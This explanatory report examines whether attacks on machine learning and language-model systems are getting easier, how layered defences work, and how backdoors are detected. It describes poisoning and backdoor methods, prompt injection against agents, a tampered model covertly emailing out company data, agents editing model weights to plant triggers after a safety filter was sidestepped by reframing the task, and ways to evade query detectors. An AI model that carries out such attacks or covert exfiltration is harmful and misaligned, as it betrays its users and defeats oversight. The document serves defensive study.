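The argument that attacks are getting easier has four premises: more systems accept material from strangers, attacks take less skill and money than before, defences have not kept pace, and agents have made successful attacks more rewarding.

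### More systems accept strangers' material

This premise is clearly true for language models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could not search the web or open a user's files. Assistants now do both, and many also keep notes about their users and run commands. Each of these features lets in text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

Developers also use more models made by strangers. RUSI, a British defence think tank, put the number of public models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, at over 2.5 million in February 2026. The security site malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories in late November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

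The premise is much weaker for the models that ordinary companies build for their own use. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about who could access their training data, models and model outputs. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its answers or not reach it at all. All six attacks in the survey, including poisoning, evasion and model extraction, were possible against some of these systems. But researchers usually assumed attackers could alter more of the training data and send more queries than these systems allowed. In one example from the paper, an outsider can alter 1% of a company's data, which is too little for most published attacks.

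Later work on how many poisoned documents an attack needs has weakened that objection for large training sets. In a set of 10 million documents, 1% is 100,000, which is 400 times the 250 that planted a backdoor triggering nonsense output in every model Souly and colleagues tested. In a company's set of 10,000 examples, 1% is only 100, and some fine-tuning backdoors needed more than that. The survey also left out people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so it describes systems that attackers have relatively few ways to reach.

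### The price of an attack

Attacks on machine learning were already cheap when researchers first estimated their cost. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models for less than 10 cents each, and in 2023 Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of a large image dataset. The finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model changed what people knew about how many documents an attacker needs, but the number may have been just as small in earlier years.

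Recent cost figures are mostly for attacks on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, altered one in about an hour for less than $100. Antipov (2026) describes her work in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* and links to her post on X. She first trained the model to write code in a different style, and it kept the new style even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The flaw appeared regularly, even when requests were on unfamiliar subjects. She also found large models easier to alter than small ones.

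Antipov gives no success rate for the experiment. Paxton-Fear controlled the training, so her ten examples can't be compared with 250 documents scattered among millions of others. Antipov also mentions no trigger, so the model may have written flawed code for everyone, and a careful user would notice that sooner than a backdoor.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by a researcher at the security company AISLE, describes a version of the attack that is harder to notice. The altered models behaved normally until someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models then put potentially malicious code into every change. Each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours to make on a single graphics processor.

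Both of these people knew how to train a model. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, tested whether an AI agent could supply that skill. They asked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to plant backdoors in five open models that interpret images. Three of the five models check images for unsafe content, and the other two read text in images.

The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up published attacks. Their instructions forbade training and automated search. An agent had to inspect a model's parameters, work out what they computed and rewrite some of them directly. It also designed the trigger, a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 256. It could try its edits on a small set of sample pictures, then submit promising versions to a server that scored them on pictures the agent never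 saw. The agents often reused parts of the network that were almost inactive, which is why the edits hardly affected ordinary pictures.

When the trigger was present, the screening models labeled "safe" 93% to 100% of the pictures they had otherwise flagged. The models that read text produced the attacker's text 78% to 100% of the time. The smallest edit changed 0.0003% of a model's parameters, and the agent's fees were under $30 per model.

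Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that planting a backdoor now takes no more than asking an agent to do it. But they wrote a step-by-step method for the agent, gave it special tools, built the scoring server and ran everything on a machine with an expensive graphics processor. The $30 covers none of this. Someone who could set all that up could probably have planted a backdoor by ordinary training. However, the preparation has to be done only once, and Dabholkar and colleagues published their instructions, so the next person starts with much of the work finished.

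Agent fees may soon hardly matter. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. After one year at that rate, $30 of agent work would cost a little over $2. Nobody has measured whether attacks are getting cheaper as fast as benchmark answers are.

Companies that sell access to agents can refuse to help with attacks. A safety filter stopped one of the six runs against the screening models, but the other five went ahead, after the researchers presented the task as harmless parameter editing. An attacker could also use an open model with its safeguards removed. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI found that the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested could be defeated.

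AI assistance doesn't improve every attack. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments to get them past training-data filters, the comments survived no more often. Official warnings about cyberattacks in general don't settle whether attacks on machine learning systems are getting easier, because most cyberattacks don't target a machine learning model. In June 2026, for example, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI is making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

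A tampered model also harms nobody until somebody runs it. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that an altered copy is a new file with a new hash, so users who insist on the developer's original release are unaffected. Attackers may find it harder to get people to install the copy than to make it.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers commonly test a new defence on existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and look for something it misses. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2020 and got past 13 published defences against evasion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection also failed once attackers adapted to them. On a smaller scale, a redesigned attack largely defeated instructions telling Kimi K2.6 not to save notes from outside documents.

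These results support the claim that defences are behind, but they don't show that the gap is growing, since defences failed in the same way five years earlier. A successful adaptive attack also doesn't show how much effort most attackers would need to break a defence. Researchers have expertise and patience that many attackers lack, so a defence they can break may still stop others.

Some defences have raised the number of attempts an attacker needs. If Anthropic's two tests of its browser agent were equally hard and attempts were independent, an attacker needed about 4 attempts on average for a hidden instruction to succeed against the unprotected version of August 2025, and about 100 that November. Copying some models took 50 times as many queries when they returned only labels instead of probabilities. The instructions about saving notes still protected Claude and Gemini against the redesigned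 attack.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is rarer. In one case, Anthropic withheld Claude's raw reasoning, and distillers had to search for ways around this. That made distillation harder but did not stop it.

### What agents add to the payoff

An attacker who fools an agent may be able to make it do anything it has access to do, including sending files or running programs, whereas fooling a classifier only produces a wrong label.

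Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, applies this to companies that run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers to keep their data in-house. This protects them from outside server operators, but an agent built on the model may still have access to the company's email account and documents. To demonstrate the danger, Kaplan altered a model so that it stole data while working on drug development. Antipov reports that the model sent the data out through its email tool without telling the user. Filtering incoming web pages and documents would not have prevented this, because the harmful behaviour was already in the model's parameters.

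Coding agents are an obvious target because they run programs. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead these agents to run an attacker's code.

These are all demonstrations by researchers. How much attackers will spend is better evidence of how much they value success. Anthropic attributed about ten times as many exchanges to companies distilling Claude in its September 2026 report as in its February 2026 report. If those attributions are right, copying a model has become valuable enough to justify running thousands of accounts.

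### What real attackers do

Predictions of widespread attacks on machine learning have been wrong before. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. At the end of 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues found only a few recorded cases, mostly by people who guessed until something worked.

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% dealt with images. Many real targets differ from the systems in these papers. Someone who posts spam on Facebook, for example, faces a chain of filters, only some of which use machine learning. The spammer may never find out which filter blocked the post, or when, and query attacks depend on that information.

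Cost explains much of the gap between the attacks described in papers and those used in practice. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of an adversarial example attack is the engineering needed to produce many varied attacks that don't share a recognisable mark, rather than the optimisation of an example. He saw little reason to prioritise adversarial examples while so many simpler attacks were getting through. This was a good argument in 2022, but AI agents now do a great deal of engineering. If they make this engineering cheap, attackers may adopt methods that previously weren't worth the cost. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened on a large scale.

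The incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". The companies that planted recommendations in assistants' memories used links on web pages. The activists behind the false report of Trump's death wrote a story and got it published as news. The laboratories that distilled Claude opened accounts and asked it questions.

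The five malicious models that malspark found among 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories in November 2026 follow the same pattern. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. The attackers had tampered with each model's template, a small script in the model file that formats every prompt, and did not need to retrain anything. In two of the models, they had also attached ordinary malware to the end of the file, and the altered template made the model begin each reply with a command to unpack and run it. The other three models directed coding agents to download and run a script when the user typed a very common phrase.

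The download count overstates the harm. The two models with attached malware accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and ThreatRoundup notes that copies from before 26 November lacked the altered template. malspark took its count the next day, so most of those copies probably couldn't start the malware. It is more troubling that the five were advertised as "uncensored" models. People who want such a model are looking for an altered copy, so checking a file against the developer's original release doesn't protect them.

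Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stated in July that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. The statement is significant because Semgrep is a security company whose own staff had shown how cheaply it can be done. But the lack of evidence is a weaker sign of safety than it would be for ordinary software, because a good backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and a scan for malware in model files would probably miss it.

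In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue from the shortage of incidents that most organisations need not pay for models trained to resist attack. Such models cost more and are less accurate, and either an attack is unlikely or a control outside the model would stop it more cheaply. They make exceptions for organisations with serious adversaries. Their argument is about what to buy, so it can be right even if attacks are getting easier. But it assumes that attacks are rare, which is harder to maintain for an assistant that reads web pages whose owners earn money by influencing it.

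If real attackers use only simple methods, an image classifier that can be fooled only by elaborate calculation is fairly safe in practice, but a language model assistant that anyone can mislead by writing a paragraph is not.

### Poisoning, queries and run-time reading

Whether poisoning is getting easier depends on whether the attacker has the model itself or can only plant data on the public web. More people can now tamper with an open-weight model because agents can supply skills they lack, but they still have to get others to install the result. No one has measured a comparable drop in difficulty for poisoning through the public web. Larger training sets give attackers more places to plant text, but published hashes have made it harder to use expired domains against several image datasets. No public case shows an outsider planting a working backdoor in a commercial language model this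 way.

Exact extraction through queries has become harder. OpenAI and Google changed the features that had exposed parts of their models for as little as $4, and no one has reported recovering the internals of a current commercial model at a similar price. Those changes don't prevent distillation, which needs only ordinary answers. Providers now raise the cost of distillation by hiding their models' reasoning and closing accounts, but the campaigns have still grown, most likely because copying a model is more valuable than it used to be.

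The strongest evidence that attacks are getting easier comes from systems that read strangers' text while they work. The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple* (2026) describes how a security engineer spent $12 on a web domain, made one edit to Wikipedia, and got several chatbots to name a made-up champion of a card game. Before assistants searched the web, a false page could reach their answers only through training. Like the hot-dog ranking, this trick works best where few other pages cover the subject.

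A single attempt to fool a well-protected agent with hidden instructions succeeds less often than it did in mid-2025. But many more agents now read email and web pages, they can do more damage when fooled, and an attacker who fails can send another message with almost no effort.

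## Securing the whole system and not only the model

An attacker who can retry with little effort will eventually fool a model that resists most attacks. Besides improving the model, developers can change the software around it so that each attempt takes more effort and a fooled model does less damage. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected this surrounding software. The team, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users and tried to break those systems.

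### What attacks on deployed systems looked like

Evtimov and colleagues found that few real attackers alter images by amounts too small to see, although most research on evasion at the time assumed they did. Attackers usually can't edit the pixels when a system uses its own camera, and those who can have no reason to keep the changes small. In one experiment they cite, Nassi and colleagues made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting images of road signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around the road. A proof that a model withstands tiny pixel changes does not cover this kind of attack.

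Many of the faults were in the ordinary code that combined several models. Suppose a face finder locates the faces in a picture and an identifier names each one. If the face finder passes on a patch of wallpaper, the identifier still returns a name, because it can only choose among names. Making either model more accurate on real faces wouldn't correct this.

Attackers also rarely succeeded on the first try, even when they knew all the software and the model's parameters. A system can therefore stop answering after several suspicious inputs, the way a bank card locks after several wrong PINs.

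Evtimov and colleagues conclude that defenders should raise the work factor, meaning the effort an attack requires, across the whole system. They take this principle from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. The best barriers take little effort to add but make attacks much harder. For example, an app that accepts only live pictures from a phone's camera forces an attacker to build a convincing object instead of uploading a doctored file. In their tests on video, such objects fooled the model in some frames and not in others, so a prediction that keeps changing can be a warning sign.

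These barriers can fail too. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes two fraudsters who got past a Chinese face recognition system in 2018 with a modified phone that bypassed the camera and fed in synthetic faces. The app apparently allowed unlimited attempts, so a limit would have made the fraud harder.

Evtimov and colleagues don't name the systems they attacked or count the faults, so readers can't check how common each kind was. Eykholt and colleagues make a similar argument from a published case. A 2023 paper described how a hospital employee could look up a patient's records without triggering the model that detects improper access. The employee needed to know the model's parameters and much of the hospital's access log. Even the partial-knowledge version of the attack assumed that the employee knew roughly 24,700 of a week's 82,500 requests,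 while Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working seven days would see about 140. Someone with wider access, such as an IT employee, could probably bypass the model.

### Four practices that are hard to carry over

Evtimov and colleagues tried to apply four standard practices from ordinary software security, where they have a good record. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, recall that Microsoft stopped all new development for two months in 2002 to fix security flaws, then made security checks a routine part of writing software. Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and SQL Server 2005 had 91% fewer than SQL Server 2000. Kumar and colleagues work at Microsoft, and other differences between the products may explain part of the fall.

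**Rejecting invalid inputs.** A web form can reject a date of birth that contains letters, but it is often unclear which inputs to a model are invalid. A self-driving car should ignore a stop sign printed on a poster, but the training datasets for such cars don't label printed signs separately from real ones. A model trained to reject invalid inputs can also be fooled, and Evtimov and colleagues left open whether a single input could fool both that model and the one it protects.

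Language models have made the practice harder still, because a legitimate email can contain a request. Companies sell detectors for hidden instructions, but *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which defences used alone proved brittle. It also reports advice from Microsoft's security response team to isolate untrusted text, block outgoing data with fixed rules and use several layers of defence. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls agent security "increasingly a systems problem" and recommends limited tool permissions, isolated environments for running code, and user approval for sensitive actions. Much of this advice is meant to limit the effects of bad inputs that still get in, as are designs that separate planning from reading.

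**Independent testing.** Outsiders find flaws that designers miss, and many security experts favour publishing a system's code so that more people can check it. Publishing a model helps attackers more than publishing code does, because they can use the model's parameters to calculate exactly how to fool it. In a simulation by Eykholt and colleagues, fooling an ordinary image classifier took about 7 queries on average with white-box access and 63 with black-box access. An attacker with a published copy can run all those queries on their own computer. Defenders also gain less from the scrutiny, because flaws in a model are harder to repair than flaws in code. Evtimov and colleagues observed that designers preferred to keep their systems secret.

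Private testing has become much more common. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues knew of one company, Facebook, with an AI red team (staff who attack their employer's systems). Many AI companies have since published their red-teaming methods. However, the tools are weaker than this testing requires. *AVISE* (2026) cites a finding that most frameworks for testing language models treat each run as an isolated event, even though a model's answers vary between runs. An attack that works 5% of the time takes about 60 runs to find with 95% probability, since $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$.

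Developers can often patch a flaw in ordinary software within days of its discovery, but a model is harder to replace because other components depend on its outputs. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems that stored a model's outputs and processed them later. The company using them had to keep the old model running beside the new one until enough new outputs had accumulated, so the old model's flaws stayed exploitable.

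Document search for language model assistants uses a model to turn each document into a list of numbers, then looks for documents whose numbers resemble those of the user's question. Lists from different models aren't comparable, so replacing this model means processing every document again.

Evtimov and colleagues suggest leaving the main model unchanged and guarding it with separate defences that engineers can update quickly. Reverting to an earlier model is also quick, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But Kumar and colleagues point out that a company can't always withdraw a model the way Microsoft withdrew Tay, particularly if it runs on customers' devices. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

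Programmers can look up known flaws in CVE, a public list that gives each flaw an identification number. Evtimov and colleagues wanted a similar database of inputs that had fooled models, with correct labels, so that everyone could train on them. Kumar and colleagues asked for a catalogue of attack methods, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, the catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks kept by the US non-profit MITRE.

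The catalogue now exists as ATLAS. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE and Microsoft created a first version in October 2020 and relaunched it under its current name in 2021. In 2024, MITRE added a system for collecting reports of AI incidents from companies, including banks, security firms and Microsoft (MITRE, 2024). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that this collaboration has produced more than 45 new techniques and 20 new case studies, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. MITRE has also used ATLAS to analyse threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and to look for steps that many attacks share, since blocking such a step can stop several attacks at once (MITRE, 2026).

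CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, which suggests more criminal activity than there was. Of the four ATLAS cases that Eykholt and colleagues examined, criminals carried out only one, the Chinese face recognition fraud. Researchers or the company's own staff carried out the others.

The CVE catalogue lists flaws in AI products that a vendor can patch, such as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, including DuckDuckGo's false answer about Donald Trump's death. Neither is the large public collection of labelled failures that Evtimov and colleagues had in mind. Companies may be reluctant to contribute to one, because an input that fools one model often fools others and there may be no patch to release with it.

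### Why practitioners neglect the risk

Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, 18 of them large, though in some small organisations one person did both jobs. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to protect their models. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, and considered attacks on models "futuristic" by comparison.

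Many analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were already secure because large companies had released them. Some organisations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to handle security. Organisations also had different concerns from researchers. Ten said poisoning would hurt them most, six said model theft, and only two said adversarial examples. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes the same mismatch and reports that most research on attacks still focuses on evasion.

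The organisations were mostly American or European, and the sample favoured security-sensitive industries, so other organisations were probably less prepared. In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes by interviewing 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

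The first obstacle was that nothing in their work led them to the subject. Clients didn't ask for protection, and company security training covered passwords and phishing. Those who heard of attacks often did so by chance, from a podcast or a blog.

They also had trouble judging their own risk. They tested models for accuracy, which is a poor measure of how a model behaves under attack, and none of them monitored a deployed model for attacks. One participant's company let clients query its models over the internet, which is all the access an attacker needs to create adversarial examples, but the participant believed that an attacker would need access to the company's internal servers.

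Even people who wanted to act faced obstacles inside their companies. The teams that collected data, trained models and handled security hardly spoke to one another, and each could assume protection was somebody else's job. Some defences also reduce accuracy. One participant said banks wouldn't accept this, because a less accurate model loses them money. Another estimated that the necessary experts would cost millions of dollars a year.

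Freelancers may not be typical, and many of those interviewed built forecasting models that outsiders could hardly reach. Neglecting attacks on such models may be reasonable, but most of the interviewees weren't in a position to make that choice deliberately.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that professionals educated in security were more concerned about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But they surveyed only 12 people. The contrast between work experience in security and in machine learning means little, because the p-values (0.035 and 0.056) fall just on either side of the usual threshold for significance.

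The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of surveyed organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The question covers tools that organisations use, many of which they buy, and a process could be anything from a supplier questionnaire to a real test.

### What several layers achieve

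Layered defence places several barriers in an attacker's way, so that one failed barrier is not enough for an attack to succeed. It suits organisations like those in the interviews, because their security teams can build some of the layers without knowing much about machine learning.

Suppose that an attacker sends an agent emails containing hidden instructions. A filter misses 20% of them. The model follows 10% of the instructions it reads. Before the agent sends anything out, a fixed rule checks the destination, and it misses 30% of the harmful actions. These rates are only illustrative. If the layers fail independently, meaning that an email that passes one is no more likely to pass the next, the share that gets through is

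$$0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.006$$

or 0.6%. The attacker needs about 167 emails on average for one success, compared with 10 if the model were the only defence.

Independence is a generous assumption. The filter and the agent may both be language models trained on similar text, so an instruction worded like a routine business request could deceive both. Suppose that a share $c$ of the attacker's emails defeats every layer for some such common reason, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If $m_i$ is the overall share that layer $i$ misses, the share that gets through is

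$$P = c + (1-c)\prod_i \frac{m_i - c}{1-c}$$

The fraction is layer $i$'s miss rate on the remaining emails, which must be lower for the layer's overall miss rate to stay the same.

| Emails that defeat every layer for a common reason | Emails that get through | Average emails per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 167 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 66 |
| 5% | 5.2% | 19 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10 |

When tested alone, each layer performs as well in the last row as in the first, but in the last row the filter and the fixed rule add nothing to the model's own resistance. Even these averages overstate the protection, because the attacker can resend an email that works. Developers should therefore test the layers together and choose ones that fail for different reasons. For example, a rule that checks only where data is going doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was.

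More layers of defense also mean more false alarms. If each of three layers independently blocks 1% of honest requests, together they block about 3%.

Layers of defence can also strengthen each other, as Eykholt and colleagues showed with small colour photographs. They combined adversarial training with a query monitor that raised an alarm when a query closely resembled one of the previous 50. The table shows how many of 100 attacks got a picture misclassified before triggering the alarm.

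| Defence | White-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training only | 100 | 100 |
| Detector only | 41 | 24 |
| Both | 7 | 13 |

Adversarial training raised the average number of queries the white-box attacker needed from about 7 to 21, which gave the detector time to flag the attack. By itself, the training looks useless here because the attacker could keep trying.

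### Whether barriers only buy time

If the model stays exploitable, an attacker who studies the barriers may eventually get round them. Evtimov and colleagues concede that their short-term measures are "only likely to last so long". Eykholt and colleagues defeated their own detector by sending harmless pictures between the attacking queries, which pushed earlier attempts out of its memory. With 35 harmless pictures between rounds, the white-box attacker's success rate against both defences rose from 7% to 25%. At about seven rounds per attack, this added only a little over 200 queries. With still more harmless pictures, nearly every attack succeeded.

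Eykholt and colleagues reply that delay is valuable because it gives the defender time to respond. The attacker doesn't know how many queries the detector remembers. An attacker who guesses too low triggers the detector, and the provider can then close the account, limit queries or make the detector more sensitive. Ordinary security also depends on delay, since few locks or passwords would withstand unlimited attempts.

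This is a good reply when the attacker has to experiment on the live system and somebody is watching. It is much weaker when the attacker can prepare the attack on a copy of the model, as with open-weight models. Eykholt and colleagues accept that only a robust model helps against someone who arrives with a finished adversarial input. The reply also fails if a single success does all the damage, for example when an agent sends out confidential files. Delay achieves nothing if nobody monitors the models for attacks, as in the companies Mink and colleagues studied.

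Some barriers stop an attack instead of only delaying it. For example, cutting off an agent's route for sending data out works no matter how many emails an attacker sends, and it would have stopped EchoLeak, but it makes the agent less useful.

### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to secure the whole system and not only the model inside it. The system must be resilient against outsiders who try to change its behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must include measures against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

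The article requires security appropriate to the circumstances and sets no maximum attack success rate, which leaves much to technical standards and to the judgement of providers and regulators. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fall under it merely because people can attack it. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for most high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

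Most government advice on the subject is voluntary. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and the FBI, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. They advise organisations to obtain data from reliable sources, record where it came from, and use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. These measures don't protect against data that was poisoned from the start.

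Newer guidance gives more attention to agents. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, written by Maia Hamin and open for comment until 18 December. Like NIST's 2025 taxonomy, it offers a shared vocabulary but sets no requirements.

Two US states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

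These laws concern extreme events, so they will add little to the shared record of failures that Evtimov and colleagues wanted. California's definition includes unauthorised access to a model's parameters only if it results in death or injury. It also includes harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. If a hidden instruction made an assistant leak one company's files, the developer would not normally have to report the leak under SB 53, though it might have duties under ordinary data-breach laws.

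## Finding out whether and how a model has been tampered with

Suppose a company's coding agent runs a script nobody asked for. The engineers first have to find out whether the fault lies in the model, since a hidden instruction on a web page could have caused the same behaviour. If it does, they need to locate it among the parameters and trace it to the training data that caused it. After a repair, they need to confirm that the fault is gone. Diagnosability covers all four tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Engineers can detect a backdoor without learning where it came from, and deleting the poisoned documents doesn't remove the backdoor from a model that has already trained on them.

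Ordinary tests rarely detect a backdoor, as the normal benchmark scores of Hu and colleagues' agents showed, because the test prompts don't contain the trigger. If a share $f$ of possible prompts contains the trigger, the chance that a test of $n$ prompts includes it at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million prompts, and a single odd answer among them would hardly change the average score.

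### Filtering the training data

A developer can look for poisoned documents before training. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 of them in a dataset of 260 million documents, and a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 1,050 is poisoned.

If the developer discards everything the filter flags, it loses only 0.1% of the data, and two or three poisoned documents remain. Investigating the flagged documents at two minutes each would take one person about 8,700 hours, or more than four working years. The developer can therefore protect the model without ever learning whether anyone attacked it. The attacker can respond by planting 25,000 documents so that 250 get through, but this takes a hundred times the effort.

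Filters can catch far less than 99% of poisoned examples, though. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on fine-tuning data made of everyday requests and short, harmless-looking answers. Models trained on this data developed a strong preference for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. One filter was a language model given a full description of the attack and its target, which no real developer would have. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the subject. A filter for unusual word frequencies flagged at most 5.4%. Less informed versions of the two filters wrongly flagged 7.8% and 3.6% of clean data, so a flag was almost no evidence that an example was poisoned. The same kinds of filter had caught every poisoned example in an older backdoor dataset.

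Having another model reword every answer gave uneven results. GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan as its favourite in 78% of answers when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data, and in 24% after the rewording. For the United Kingdom, the figure rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which doesn't fairly describe the Reagan result.

This attack needs much more control over the data than planting web pages does. The main datasets contained only poisoned examples, and when the researchers mixed in clean ones, success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack therefore mainly threatens developers who fine-tune on a dataset supplied entirely by a stranger.

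Questioning the finished models worked better than filtering their data. A judge model found something odd in the pro-Reagan model's answers every time, but it also did so 30% of the time for a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

### Recovering the trigger from a suspect model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor in a model's parameters contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the backdoor's trigger without knowing what the backdoor does.

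The scanner exploits the fact that models often memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing, under 510 different settings for choosing words. Much of the resulting text repeats fine-tuning data, often including the trigger. The scanner picks out phrases that recur, places each candidate $x$ in front of some ordinary prompts and computes

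$$\text{score}(x) = \gamma\,A(x) + \delta\,E(x) + \zeta\,B(x)$$

Here $A$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, $E$ measures how unpredictable the model's output is, and $B$ is the log-probability of the answer it would normally give. The other symbols are weights. All three quantities tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt and produces a narrow range of outputs unlike its usual ones. The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

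The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. In the fixed-sentence test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even at a rate of 1%, scanning a million models on a site like Hugging Face would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. If one model in 10,000 had a fixed-sentence backdoor, the same scan would find about 88 of the 100 bad ones. Flagged models are easier to investigate than flagged documents, however, because each comes with a candidate trigger that a person can try.

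The scanner needs the model's parameters, so customers who can only send queries can't use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on fixed triggers, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to a topic instead. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts related to that topic, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test used a single setting for choosing words, so it tested the scanner's premise rather than the whole scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes other methods for finding triggers defined by meaning. These methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

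A trigger can also leave traces in the parameters that can be found without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary, and it put one of the trigger's tokens first. The researchers then broke three successive versions of their rule for choosing which part of the model to trust, each time with an attack that required few resources. In eight models altered to resist the method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the model, but the method no longer picked that part.

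### Reading a model's internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A backdoor has to act through these activations, so researchers can look for patterns that appear only when the trigger is present.

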